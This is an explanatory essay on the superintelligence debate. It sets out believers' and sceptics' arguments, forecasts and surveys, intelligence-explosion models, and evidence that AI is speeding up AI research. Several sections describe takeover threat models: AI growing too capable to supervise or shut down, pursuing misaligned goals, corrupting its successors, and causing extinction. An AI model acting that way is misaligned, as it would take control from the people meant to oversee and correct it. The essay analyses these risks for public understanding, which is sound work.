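# Believers and sceptics in the public debate on superintelligence, and whether a catastrophe would need malicious machines

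## What is the dispute about superintelligence, and who are the two camps?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) defines a superintelligence as a system that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. Chess programs have outplayed every human for decades, but they don't qualify because they excel in only one domain. Believers expect superintelligent machines soon and fear that they could wipe humanity out or take control of its future. Sceptics think that nobody will ever build one, that the day is too far off to worry about now, or that the talk is hype from people with something to sell. Some sceptics also argue that a machine could turn on us only if it were malicious, and that a computer can't be malicious because it has no inner life.

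The idea of superintelligence is older than the dispute. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) gave it its classic form. Its author, I. J. Good, was a British mathematician who had been chief statistician in Alan Turing's code-breaking team during the Second World War. He defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, he argued, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and there would "unquestionably" follow an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control."

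Good's "unquestionably" is too strong. His argument requires each improvement to make the next one roughly as easy to find. If improvements get harder to find faster than the designers get cleverer, the explosion stops, and the passage does not rule this out. Good also saw a need for the machine, and opens the paper by declaring that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century.

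### Explosion and singularity

An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI systems design better AI systems, so that capability rises very fast. People often use "singularity" for the same thing, but the word is vaguer. It roughly means a supposed turning point at which accelerating progress produces superintelligence and human affairs change in ways no one can predict. The mathematician John von Neumann spoke in the 1950s of "some essential singularity in the history of the race", and the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge and the inventor Ray Kurzweil later made the term popular.

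Authors have used the term "singularity" in such different ways that critics wondered whether it meant anything. Amnon Eden tried to clarify it in *The Singularity Controversy* (2016). Co-editing a volume in which believers and critics rebutted one another had convinced him that the debate was legitimate but badly confused. In his view, all the careful accounts share three features.

One feature of the singularity is acceleration, in which some quantity grows at an ever faster rate. For Good the quantity is intelligence, for Kurzweil it is the computing power that a dollar buys, and for the economist Robin Hanson it is the growth of the economy. Another feature is discontinuity, a break in history past which our usual ways of understanding and predicting fail. Eden compares this break to the event horizon of a black hole. An outside observer cannot see past the horizon, and people living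 before the singularity cannot foresee what comes after it. Authors disagree about whether the break would take hours or decades. The third feature is superintelligence itself, a level of ability at which measures such as IQ are no longer informative.

A person can accept some of these and reject others. Eden's example is the physicist Eric Chaisson, who accepts acceleration and even the coming of superintelligence but sees no discontinuity. Chaisson argues that superintelligence would be one more step in a long series on a cosmic scale. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in July 2026 that "we are now in the singularity" while describing a single exponential curve with no decisive tipping point. By Eden's test, that is acceleration without discontinuity, which is much less than von Neumann had in mind.

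Eden also distinguishes two events called the singularity. In the machine singularity, software becomes smarter than people, which writers often describe as a threat to human existence. In the posthuman singularity, people become superintelligent by merging their biology with technology, which writers usually describe as a triumph over disease, ageing and hunger. Kurzweil is the best-known proponent of the hopeful version. In his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, he forecast human-level AI by 2029 and the singularity by 2045, and he repeated both dates in 2024. So an author who promises an end to ageing and another who warns of extinction may be describing different events rather than disagreeing. The pairing of machines with fear and posthumans with hope is only rough, since Bostrom writes about machines and thinks the result could be extremely good.

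### The believers' name, and how a critic took it over

Yudkowsky (2001), in *Re: Transhumanist Definitions*, a glossary he posted to a mailing list, credits the word "Singularitarian" to Mark Plus in 1991. Plus belonged to the Extropians, a group who wanted to overcome human limits through technology, and he used the word to mean only someone who believes in the concept of a singularity. He did little with it, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a young writer on AI who wanted to start a movement, asked him for ownership of the word and got it. Yudkowsky recalls this in a remark quoted in the entry on the subject at the Alignment Forum, a website for research on making AI safe.

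Yudkowsky narrowed the word "Singularitarian" from anyone who expected a singularity to hopeful activists who worked to bring one about. A mailing list for Singularitarians opened in March 1999, and its announcement, *LIST: Singularitarians*, gave the members' aim as bringing about the Singularity "as fast as possible". *The Singularitarian Principles* (Yudkowsky, 2000) defined a Singularitarian as someone who thinks it desirable to create greater-than-human intelligence by technology "and who works to that end." Yudkowsky hoped for endless growth for every human being, but he also saw that superintelligences might have no particular reason to be fond of us, and then "we get broken up into spare atoms". He even wondered whether the machines might be right to do this. He soon came to doubt that high intelligence brings kindness, and he turned from trying to build such a machine quickly to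 working out how to make one safe.

Other people used the word "Singularitarian" more loosely. In 2005 Kurzweil applied it to himself and to anyone who understands the Singularity and has thought about what it implies for their own life. A few people still use the name proudly. Transpolitica's *The Singularitarian Stance* is by someone who has it on his business card.

Its best-known hostile use grew out of an argument over two books. In 2014 Oxford University Press published both Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and *The 4th Revolution*, by the Oxford philosopher Luciano Floridi, about how information technology changes our picture of ourselves. John Searle, an American philosopher who had argued for decades that running a program is not enough to give something a mind, reviewed the two together in the *New York Review of Books* of 9 October. Hibbard (2014) answered the review on 20 September,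 in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"*, so it was circulating before its cover date. In November the roboticist Rodney Brooks, in Robohub's *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014), told people worried about malevolent AI to "relax. Chill." Floridi had meanwhile complained about the review in a letter, which the *New York Review of Books* printed with Searle's reply. The two men argued about the nature of information and said almost nothing about superintelligence.

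Floridi came back to the subject in the spring of 2015. In an essay for a newsletter of the American Philosophical Association, Floridi, in *Singularitarians, AItheists, and Why the Problem with Artificial Intelligence is H.A.L.*, divides the public debate into two "Churches". The Church of Singularitarians has three dogmas:

1. Some form of artificial superintelligence is likely to arrive in the foreseeable future.
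2. Humanity runs a major risk of being dominated by it.
3. A primary duty of the present generation is to make sure either that it never arrives or that it is benign.

Floridi's Singularitarian is worried about the Singularity and might well want to stop it, whereas Yudkowsky's definition of 2000 described someone working to bring it about.

Floridi calls the members of the other Church "AItheists", for lack of a better word. They hold that computers are just Turing machines, devices that shuffle symbols according to rules. In their view, such devices respond to the form of the symbols and never to their meaning, so computers can never think, know or be conscious. The AItheists conclude that there is no real AI, and therefore nothing about it to fear.

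Floridi rejects both camps. He allows that a superintelligence is logically possible but finds it "utterly implausible", because nobody has any idea how to begin engineering one, and he thinks the worry distracts people from real evils such as poverty and environmental disaster. He has more sympathy with the AItheists and agrees that machines do not think, but he thinks they are wrong to infer that the machines don't matter. Devices "no cleverer than a toaster" outperform us at more and more tasks, they are changing how we live and see ourselves, and people may misuse them on a huge scale. The initials in his title stand for "Humanity At Large", which he takes to be the actual problem.

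"Singularitarian" and "AItheist" are Floridi's labels, from a polemical essay, and hardly anyone in the debate fits them well. Bostrom is the obvious candidate for a Singularitarian, yet he drops the word "singularity" in his first chapter, complaining of its "unholy (yet almost millenarian) aura", and says that his case need not rely on extrapolating growth curves. He is not especially confident about early arrival either. The median estimate in the expert surveys he cites was a 90 percent chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2075, which Bostrom thought left too little room for delay. He does accept something like the third dogma, and thinks it would hold even if the probability were moderately small. On the other side, Brooks is not an AItheist, since he says that machines with a will or intentions of their own are far off, not that they are impossible. Even Searle, whom Floridi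 names as an AItheist, objected to the idea that computation alone makes a mind, and treated building an artificial brain that does what real brains do as a different project.

Floridi's division also has a flaw. He sorts people by whether they believe in "true AI", meaning machines with minds, like the ones in films. But Bostrom defines superintelligence by performance, so someone could accept the AItheists' whole argument about thinking and still hold all three Singularitarian dogmas.

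### Four questions in place of two camps

It works better to ask people separately whether superintelligence is possible, whether it is near, whether it would be dangerous, and whether the danger depends on the machine's motive. Answering yes to one of these questions settles very little about the others.

The fourth question requires distinguishing malice from indifference. Malice here means wanting harm to others for its own sake. Indifference means pursuing a goal that gives human welfare no weight, without any hostility. The two are easy to confuse. Floridi's later essay *Should we be afraid of AI?* (2016) calls the machines that people fear "evil" in the first paragraph, but soon afterwards describes them as pursuing their own ends regardless of the effects on human lives, which is indifference.

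People in this debate also confuse two other ideas. One is consciousness, which means subjective experience. A system is conscious if there is something it is like to be that system. A person with a burnt hand feels pain, but a smoke alarm, as far as anyone can tell, feels nothing when it goes off.

Behaviour is goal-directed when a system chooses it for its expected outcome and adjusts it when something gets in the way. A chess program behaves this way when it gives up a knight to win a queen, whether or not it feels anything about winning.

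Searle thought the threat depended on consciousness. In lines quoted by the computer scientist Hibbard, Searle wrote that if we fear "a maliciously motivated superintelligence", the motivation has to be real, which requires consciousness. Hibbard replied that Searle had this backwards, because the danger lies in what the machine does.

| | Is it possible? | Is it near? | Is it dangerous? | Does the danger depend on motive? |
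|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | Yes | Yes, with the singularity around 2045 | Hopeful on balance, since people merge with the technology | His forecast does not turn on this |
| Bostrom | Yes | Perhaps: a sizeable chance by mid-century, but it could take much longer | Yes, though the outcome could also be extremely good | No, indifference is enough |
| Floridi | Logically yes, but "utterly implausible" | No | It would be if it came, but the serious danger is human misuse | The motives that worry him are human ones |
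| Brooks | He does not rule it out | No | No cause for alarm now | The fear he answers is of malevolent AI |
| Searle | Not through computation alone | For computers, the question does not arise | Not from computers acting by themselves | Yes, and a real motive requires consciousness |

Floridi's entry under danger is surprising. He says that if some kind of superintelligence were to appear, "we would be in deep trouble", and adds that the same goes for the Four Horsemen of the Apocalypse. So he and Bostrom differ mainly over how likely superintelligence is, and fast progress in AI ought to bring him closer to Bostrom's view. Such progress need not have changed Searle's view, because he could have gone on saying that a computer, however capable, had no motives and so could not set out to destroy anyone.

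## Why do some people expect superintelligence soon, and fear it?

People who fear superintelligence usually reason in five steps:

1. AI systems reach human level at nearly all cognitive work. Such a system often goes by the name of artificial general intelligence, or AGI.
2. Those systems do much of the work of AI research and speed it up, so that superintelligence follows soon afterwards.
3. The systems become too capable for people to supervise, correct or switch off reliably.
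4. The systems pursue goals that do not match ours, which researchers call misalignment.
5. People lose control of the future and cannot get it back. At worst, everyone dies.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that a superintelligence might be as far ahead of us as we are ahead of frogs or fieldmice, and that countries racing to build one first risk cutting corners on safety.

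Steps 1 and 2 concern timing, and steps 4 and 5 concern danger. Step 3 concerns both, because more time makes people more likely to work out how to keep control. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026) gives several reasons why speed is dangerous in itself. If AI research sped up, safety research and public understanding might not keep pace with new capabilities. Bigger jumps from one model to the next would leave society less chance to learn from the harm that moderately powerful systems do. A single misaligned system that worked on its successors could corrupt all of them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, accepts in *When AI builds itself* that AI able to build its own successors might increase the risk of humans losing control.

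Someone can accept the steps about danger and still think that human-level AI is a century away. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded, made this point in *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines*. Safe AGI may be much harder to build than AGI, so learning that AGI was 200 years away would be little comfort if safe AGI was 250 years away. Kurzweil, by contrast, expects the machines early and is hopeful about what they will do. The danger also doesn't strictly require step 2, because people could lose control to machines that improved slowly, though they would have more time to prevent it.

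### Forecasts and surveys

Kurzweil's and Bostrom's forecasts differ a lot, though critics often group them together. Kurzweil gives 2029 as the date when a machine will pass the Turing test, by conversing so well that judges take it for a person, and he expects the singularity about fifteen years later.

Bostrom gave no such dates in 2014. He relied partly on a survey he had run with the philosopher Vincent Müller. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) describes the survey, a short questionnaire sent to four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. The median answers from one group, the most cited authors in AI, gave a 10 percent chance by 2024 of AI that could do most human jobs as well as a typical person, a 50 percent chance by 2050 and a 90 percent chance by 2070, provided that nothing interrupted scientific progress. For all four groups together, the median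 date for a 90 percent chance was 2075, which Bostrom found overconfident. Searle nevertheless described him in a review as announcing that intelligent computers would come "soon".

Bostrom did expect AI to move quickly from human level to superintelligence. The experts expected this step to take longer, up to 30 years.

Past forecasts gave good reason for caution. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions of human-level AI made since 1950, and found that people tended to put it 15 to 25 years ahead, whatever year they were writing in. Experts and non-experts gave much the same answers. Brooks cited this study when he told everyone to relax. Sotala replied that if nobody knows when human-level AI will arrive, Brooks doesn't know that it is far away.

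*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), the largest later survey, found shorter timelines. In the autumn of 2023, 2,778 researchers who had recently published in one of six leading venues estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined forecast gave a 10 percent chance by 2027 and a 50 percent chance by 2047. In the previous survey, a year earlier, the 50 percent date had been 2060.

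The 2047 date is not very reliable, because the answers varied widely with the wording and format of the question. When Grace and colleagues asked other respondents about every occupation instead of every task, the date for an even chance was 2116, although a machine that can do every task can presumably do every job. Among respondents asked about tasks, those who had to name the year when the chance would reach 50 percent put it 17 years ahead, while those who had to give the chance for particular years gave answers that implied 34 years.

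The survey is also the usual source for the claim that AI researchers put the risk of extinction at 5 percent. That was the median answer when Grace and colleagues asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The mean was 16.2 percent, because a minority gave very high numbers. Another group estimated the probability that people's *inability to control* advanced AI would cause the same outcome, and their median was 10 percent. This is odd, because losing control is only one of the ways AI advances could cause that outcome, so it can't be more likely than all of them together. The numbers are therefore rough, but they are evidence that many researchers in the field don't consider extinction absurd. Depending on the question, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance to an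 outcome about as bad as extinction. Still, 68 percent thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones.

Only 15 percent of the researchers invited took part, and whom a survey includes can affect the results more than how its questions are worded. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how the audience at a Harvard event answered a slightly altered version of the extinction question. Before the event, their median answer was between 40 and 60 percent. People who choose to attend an event on AI risk are more worried about it than most, so the result is weak evidence of what experts think.

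Forecast timelines from inside the leading companies are now much shorter than those of 2023. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, expects AGI within two to three years, by which he means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, The Free Press Journal reported in October 2026. His co-founder Shane Legg puts the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50 percent, and provisionally at 65 percent, according to a November 2026 report by Digg. Legg's term sets a lower bar, an AI that can do the kinds of thinking that people can typically do. Altman said in 2025 that OpenAI would build a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028, according to Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing* (2026). These people know more than outsiders about unreleased systems, but they also run companies whose value depends on what investors expect. None of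 these forecasts is about superintelligence, and getting from AGI in 2028 to superintelligence soon afterwards requires step 2.

### When does an intelligence explosion run away?

Good's argument for an intelligence explosion left open whether improvements get harder to find faster than the designers get better at finding them. A simple model shows how much depends on this. Suppose the first doubling of AI capability takes two years, and each later doubling takes a fixed fraction, *q*, of the time of the one before. If *q* is one half, the doublings take two years, then one year, then six months, and so on. The total never reaches four years, however many doublings there are, so capability passes every finite level before the end of year four. Ord recounts that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff worked out this example in 1985.

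If *q* is below 1, all the doublings together take 2/(1 − *q*) years, so capability grows without limit within that time. If *q* is 1, capability doubles every two years for ever, which is ordinary exponential growth. If *q* is above 1, each doubling takes longer than the last, so growth slows.

| *q* | Time for ten doublings (about 1,000 times the capability) | Length of the eleventh doubling | What happens |
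|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 years | 17 hours | Runs away by year 4 |
| 0.9 | 13 years | 8 months | Runs away by year 20 |
| 1 | 20 years | 2 years | Steady exponential growth |
| 1.25 | 67 years | 19 years | Fades |

Two things determine *q*. If AI systems do the research, doubling their capability doubles the research they do in a month, which would halve the time to the next doubling if it needed the same amount of research. But it may need more, because people and machines find the easy ideas first. If each doubling needs *h* times as much research as the one before, then *q* = *h*/2, so growth runs away when *h* is less than 2 and slows when *h* is greater than 2. Economists describe the same process with the equation d*A*/d*t* = *kA*^*r*, where *A* is capability, *k* is a constant and *r* measures how strongly capability feeds back into its own growth. Each doubling then takes 2^(1 −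 *r*) times as long as the last, so growth runs away when *r* is greater than 1.

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that growth like this could last long enough to matter. Rendall and colleagues, who take the explosion seriously, list his *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2025) among what might be the strongest pieces against it. Thorstad argues that an extraordinary claim about growth needs extraordinary evidence, and that the evidence we have points the other way. He reasons that good ideas get harder to find, research can move no faster than its slowest essential part, and chips will run into physical limits.

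The best-known evidence that ideas get harder to find comes from chips. Economists led by Nicholas Bloom found in 2020 that keeping chip density doubling on schedule took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. In the model, that increase is too small to prevent an explosion. Spread over some twenty doublings, it means that each doubling needed only about 15 percent more research than the one before, and growth would fade only if that figure were above 100 percent. The model does overstate the case for an explosion, because it assumes that doubling research capacity halves the time research takes. In practice, researchers who work side by side duplicate some of each other's work.

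Thorstad's point about bottlenecks is harder to answer. Suppose AI did 90 percent of the work of AI research instantly, and the other 10 percent, such as waiting for experiments to finish or for factories to make chips, took as long as ever. Research would then go ten times as fast, but improving the AI could not speed it up further until something shortened the wait.

Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows more slowly than the resources used to produce it. In chess, for example, exponential growth in computing power has produced roughly steady gains in rating. A point Ord makes for another purpose is a good reply. A chess rating is the logarithm of a player's strength, where strength determines the odds of winning. So the same programs improve steadily when measured by rating, but exponentially when measured by their odds of beating a given opponent. It is unclear which scale is right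 for intelligence in general.

Ord thinks true runaway growth is harder than many recent models suggest. Those models treat improvement as continuous, but a company trains a system, uses it to help design the next one, and then trains that. Ord calls the length of one such cycle the generation time. If the generation time can't shrink below some minimum, only a finite number of cycles can happen before any given date. Each cycle adds a finite amount, so capability stays finite however large the improvements are. Runaway growth in the mathematical sense requires the generation time to fall quickly towards zero. Ord thinks this is very unlikely, because some steps, such as training a large model, will always take some minimum time.

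That removes the infinity, but not necessarily the danger. In the earlier example, each doubling takes half as long as the last. If each trip round the loop doubles capability and takes at least a month, the first five doublings take just under four years. After that, capability doubles every month, or increases 4,096-fold every year. Ord expects a phase of very fast exponential growth like this, followed by a levelling-off as the systems approach the limits of their hardware, algorithms or training data. Nobody knows how far above human ability those limits lie. He adds that even a tenfold speed-up, without an explosion, would fit a decade of progress into each year and bring many of the same dangers. The bottleneck example also caps the speed-up at ten times, so Thorstad could be right about the explosion and step 3 could still be a serious worry.

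AI researchers are split on this. Grace and colleagues asked them how likely it was that, if AI did nearly all research, technological progress would become more than ten times faster within five years. The median answer was roughly 50 percent, as in 2016 and 2022. But the median respondent gave only a 10 percent chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at all professions two years after reaching human level, and a 60 percent chance after thirty years.

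### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

Until recently, people argued about this feedback loop with almost no data. The best evidence so far comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models. Anthropic gave METR's researchers access to internal data and staff for eleven weeks, and in November 2026 they published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported that progress on Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores was 1.9 times as fast as before, or roughly two years of progress in one.

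Faster progress in AI doesn't prove that AI is causing the acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause it, and very roughly attributes 80 percent of it to the use of AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). But Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), which found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of capability across the field, attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. A new technique like this can speed up progress for a while without any feedback loop.

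METR's figure calls for caution for other reasons too. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and may overstate the real improvement. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look better than it is. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts, saying the details were commercially sensitive and would show rivals how to go faster. He also noted METR's conclusion that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

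Anthropic's employees report far larger gains. In informal polls, those using the best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive on average. METR gave these answers little weight, with good reason. In a trial by METR (2025), software developers took 19 percent longer on tasks when they could use AI tools, yet they believed the tools had made them faster. The tools have improved greatly since then, so the 19 percent figure is out of date, but people may be no better at judging their own speed.

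Thomas Kwa of METR tried to avoid relying on self-reports by starting from the amount of code Anthropic produces. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Coding is only part of research, but Kwa (2026) calculates that if the code is as good as before, coding agents alone more than doubled what each researcher got done, though some of his colleagues disagree.

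In October 2026, by contrast, Google DeepMind reported no significant overall acceleration of its AI research. iXBT's *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ* (2026) summarises the finding, which appeared in the company's safety report on its model Gemini 4 Argon. AI wrote more than 75 percent of the company's production code, but about 88 percent of changes still needed human edits, and people still chose the research directions and designed the experiments. The company's internal capability index had risen by 0.118 points a month since April, against 0.091 before, but the difference was not statistically significant. Argon scored above the trend, which the company put down to more investment and computing power. In the same week, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said that the company was getting onto the track of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

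The two companies' results are closer than they look. Google's index rose about 1.3 times as fast as before, the low end of the range METR considered plausible for Anthropic. The companies use different indexes and Google's data cover only a few months, so Google's progress may have accelerated modestly or not at all. Anthropic may also be further along.

Neither result amounts to an explosion. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that a naive extrapolation of METR's findings puts full self-improvement less than a year away. iXBT reports that staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, questioned by the firm Gladstone AI, estimated that it was 3 to 12 months away. But a pace that has doubled once may double again or stay where it is, and Ord shows that no measurement over a limited period can settle which curve progress is following.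 METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress over the next twelve months, though its researchers had changed their minds about this several times and were not confident. The evidence makes it likely that the feedback loop exists, at least at Anthropic, but does not yet show whether each turn of the loop makes the next one quicker.

### "If anyone builds it, everyone dies"

The starkest version of the case is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI. They argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present techniques and understanding, every human being will die. They think nobody can know when someone will build it, but they are sure of the danger and call for an international ban.

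Yudkowsky and Soares base their argument on how companies make AI. Engineers do not write a modern AI system's goals into it. They adjust billions of numbers until the system behaves well in training, and nobody can read from the numbers what it will pursue in circumstances that training never covered. The two writers compare this to evolution, which favoured ancestors who sought out energy-rich food but produced people who enjoy sweeteners that contain no energy. They argue that a superintelligence would likewise pursue strange things its makers never intended, and would have no use for us. They also think that people could not master superintelligence by failing and trying again, as they normally do with a dangerous technology, because nobody would survive the first failure.

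Clara Collier, the editor of *Asterisk* magazine, objected in a review that the claim about a single try assumes a sudden leap in capability, an assumption the book does little to defend. If AI improves gradually, engineers can learn how their methods fail on systems too weak to kill anyone, and fix the methods before stronger systems arrive. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that there must still be a first system strong enough to defeat humanity. Even a method that had worked on every weaker system would then be used in conditions that nobody had been able to test.

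This is a fair reply, but it doesn't justify near-certainty. Engineers often build things that work the first time in conditions they could only partly test. How often they succeed depends on how well they understand what they are building and how much the new conditions differ from the old. Engineers understand AI poorly, which favours Yudkowsky and Soares. How much the conditions differ depends on the size of the jump from one system to the next, so the speed of AI research matters even to an argument that gives no dates. If Anthropic now makes two years' progress in one, its engineers have half as long to learn from each level of capability before they reach the next.

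## What do the sceptics deny, and how have their claims held up?

Sceptics about superintelligence deny different things. Floridi says superintelligence is too implausible to worry about. Brooks wrote in 2014 that machines able to threaten us were centuries away. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue in *The AI Con* (2025) that talk of the idea is hype that serves the companies that sell AI. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to be very powerful, but think it will spread slowly and stay under human control, as electricity did.

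Better AI refutes some of these claims but not others, so it matters which ones a sceptic makes. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Yampolskiy (2021) sorts more than thirty objections into six categories and compares people who dismiss the risks of AI to people who deny climate change. The comparison is unfair for superintelligence, because scientists can measure warming but can't test a machine that doesn't exist yet. Yampolskiy acknowledges that the evidence about such machines is weaker.

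### Is superintelligence too implausible to worry about?

Floridi argues that none of the usual reasons for expecting a superintelligence is any good, but he doesn't try to prove that building one is impossible.

Some believers argue that if a superintelligence appeared, we would be in deep trouble. Floridi agrees, but he uses a joke about the Four Horsemen of the Apocalypse to point out that an if-then statement can be true even when the "if" part will never happen. His logic is right, but the chance of disaster is the chance that superintelligence arrives multiplied by the chance of disaster if it does, and Floridi has granted that the second number is high. The risk therefore depends mainly on the first number, which doesn't have to be large to matter. If the chance of superintelligence this century were only 5 percent, the chance of deep trouble would be nearly 5 percent on his own view.

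Other believers say only that superintelligence *could* happen. Floridi (2022) replies in *Ultraintelligent Machines, Singularity, and Other Sci-fi Distractions about AI* that this claim is easy to make, since anything that involves no contradiction could happen. "I could be sick tomorrow" is worth acting on if you already feel unwell, but "I could be a butterfly that dreams to be a human being" is not. He adds Bertrand Russell's example of a china teapot that orbits the sun and is too small for any telescope to find. Nobody can prove that the teapot isn't there, but that is no reason to believe in it. When a colleague argued that people had been wrong to think flight impossible and might be wrong about AI too, Floridi answered that you could say the same about becoming immortal.

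Floridi wins that exchange, but flight is a better example than he allows. Birds had always shown that something heavier than air could fly. Human brains likewise show that a physical system can be generally intelligent, whereas nobody has ever met an immortal. This makes superintelligence much more credible than the teapot, although brains don't show that a computer can do what they do, or that anything can be far more intelligent than a person.

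Floridi also says he would change his mind if something in present or foreseeable computer science made superintelligence "even remotely plausible". In 2015 it was reasonable to say that nothing did. That is much harder to say now that METR has found Anthropic's models improving about twice as fast as before, probably because AI is helping with the research.

He answers people who point to recent progress with an argument he credits to the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, that climbing a tree is not the first step towards the moon, and a car that can park itself is not on its way to having a mind of its own. This was a good objection to much of the AI of 2015, when a program that parked cars could do nothing else. It is weaker against language models, which write code, translate and answer legal questions without a separate program for each.

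Believers often cite growth curves such as Moore's law, which says that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Floridi answers with a joke from *The Economist*. The average turkey weighed 13.2 pounds in 1929 and over 30 pounds in 2014, so if the trend continues, turkeys will be as big as people in 150 years and will dwarf the planet within 6,000. The arithmetic is sound, since the growth works out at about 1 percent a year, but the forecast is silly because growth that begins exponentially often slows and stops, following an S-shaped curve.

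This refutes the idea that a rising curve must rise for ever, but it doesn't show where the curve will flatten. The early part of an S-curve reveals very little about its ceiling. On a logistic curve, the standard version, something that has reached a tenth of its ceiling is only 10 percent below where pure exponential growth would have put it. We can be sure that turkeys will stop growing well short of planetary size because we know how much legs and hearts can support, but nobody knows of a similar limit that would stop AI at the human level. Ord also expects AI's growth to level off, and this doesn't reassure him.

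In *Humans have nothing to fear from intelligent machines*, Floridi (2016) makes the better point that Moore's law measures computing power, not intelligence. He expected his robot vacuum cleaner to get cheaper and better at cleaning floors, but never to book itself a holiday with his credit card. More computing power did not have to produce more general abilities, but it did once engineers used it to train large networks on enormous amounts of text.

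Floridi backed his opinion with a bet. In 2013 Eric Schmidt, then Google's executive chairman, said that many people in AI thought a computer would pass the Turing test within five years. The Loebner Prize, a competition for programs that hold conversations, offered a gold medal to any program that passed. In 2015 Floridi promised to eat a plateful of aubergine, which he hates, if any program won the gold medal before 16 July 2018. None did. Schmidt's experts had been too optimistic, and Floridi had already warned against asking people with financial reasons to call something possible.

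In 2022 Floridi wrote that no AI had ever passed the Turing test, which he considered a very low bar. He said the programs all kept failing in the same way and relied on tricks from the 1960s. His account was soon out of date. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025) that judges who chatted for five minutes with a person and a program took GPT-4.5 for the person 73 percent of the time when it was told to play a human character. Floridi had also mocked a prize-winning program. Told that a car could not fit in a parking space "because it was too small" and asked what was too small, the program replied that it was not a walking encyclopaedia. Current chatbots answer this kind of question easily.

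Floridi could say that none of this refutes him, because he compares the Turing test to a driving test, which safe drivers must pass but some unsafe drivers pass too. He can no longer cite machines' failures to pass the test as evidence, though. He also argued that nobody knew how to begin building a real AI, partly because we understand our own brains poorly. Engineers still understand brains poorly, but most of the progress since then hasn't required that understanding.

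Floridi says that AI separates agency from intelligence, so that machines do more and more tasks better than we do without thinking at all. Much of his case is therefore consistent with machines improving, but this view no longer supports his dismissal of superintelligence. If machines can beat us at one task after another without thinking, they might eventually beat us at nearly all of them, which would be enough to meet Bostrom's definition.

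### Is it centuries away?

Brooks based his scepticism on how little machines could then do. In his Robohub essay he argued that deep learning, the method behind the advances of the time, covered only a small part of intelligence. A program could learn to recognise pictures of cats without knowing that cats are more like dogs than like salamanders. It couldn't explain how it knew a fact or what would follow if the fact were false, and it had no goals. Brooks thought a machine would need all these abilities to be a threat, as well as a direct understanding of the world, hands or other tools better than ours, and enough insight into people to outwit them.

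He thought each of these was harder than getting a winged aircraft to land on a branch, which birds do all the time but engineers managed only after more than a century of powered flight. He therefore thought that building a machine with a will of its own would take thousands of scientists and engineers "most likely, centuries". If we were "spectacularly lucky", he wrote, the next thirty years would bring AI "with the intentionality of a lizard", and robots that used it would probably not really be aware of us. By intentionality he seems to mean having wants and acting on them, whereas philosophers use the word for the way a belief or a desire is about something.

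Brooks's forecast runs until 2044, but it set an upper limit on what we could hope for, so it can fail early and, judged by behaviour, already has. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) describes a test in which he and his colleagues got AI agents (programs that carry out tasks over many steps) to build an app and upload it to Apple's App Store. Language models can also do most of what Brooks listed as missing. They can compare cats with salamanders, give reasons for their answers and work out what would follow if a fact were false, though their reasons are not always accurate.

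Someone could insist that these programs don't really know or want anything. That is close to Searle's objection, and no amount of useful behaviour would refute it.

Brooks's claims about robots have held up better. Robohub noted in November 2026 that the latest report from AI100, a long-running study of AI based at Stanford, lists AI that acts in the physical world among the great open challenges. This is less comforting than it sounds, because Brooks's own list accepted "other tools" in place of hands, and a program with an internet connection has plenty of tools.

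His estimate of "centuries" could still be right for superintelligence, which nobody has built. But he based it on a list of things machines couldn't do, and they can now do many of them, so anyone who still predicts centuries needs new reasons.

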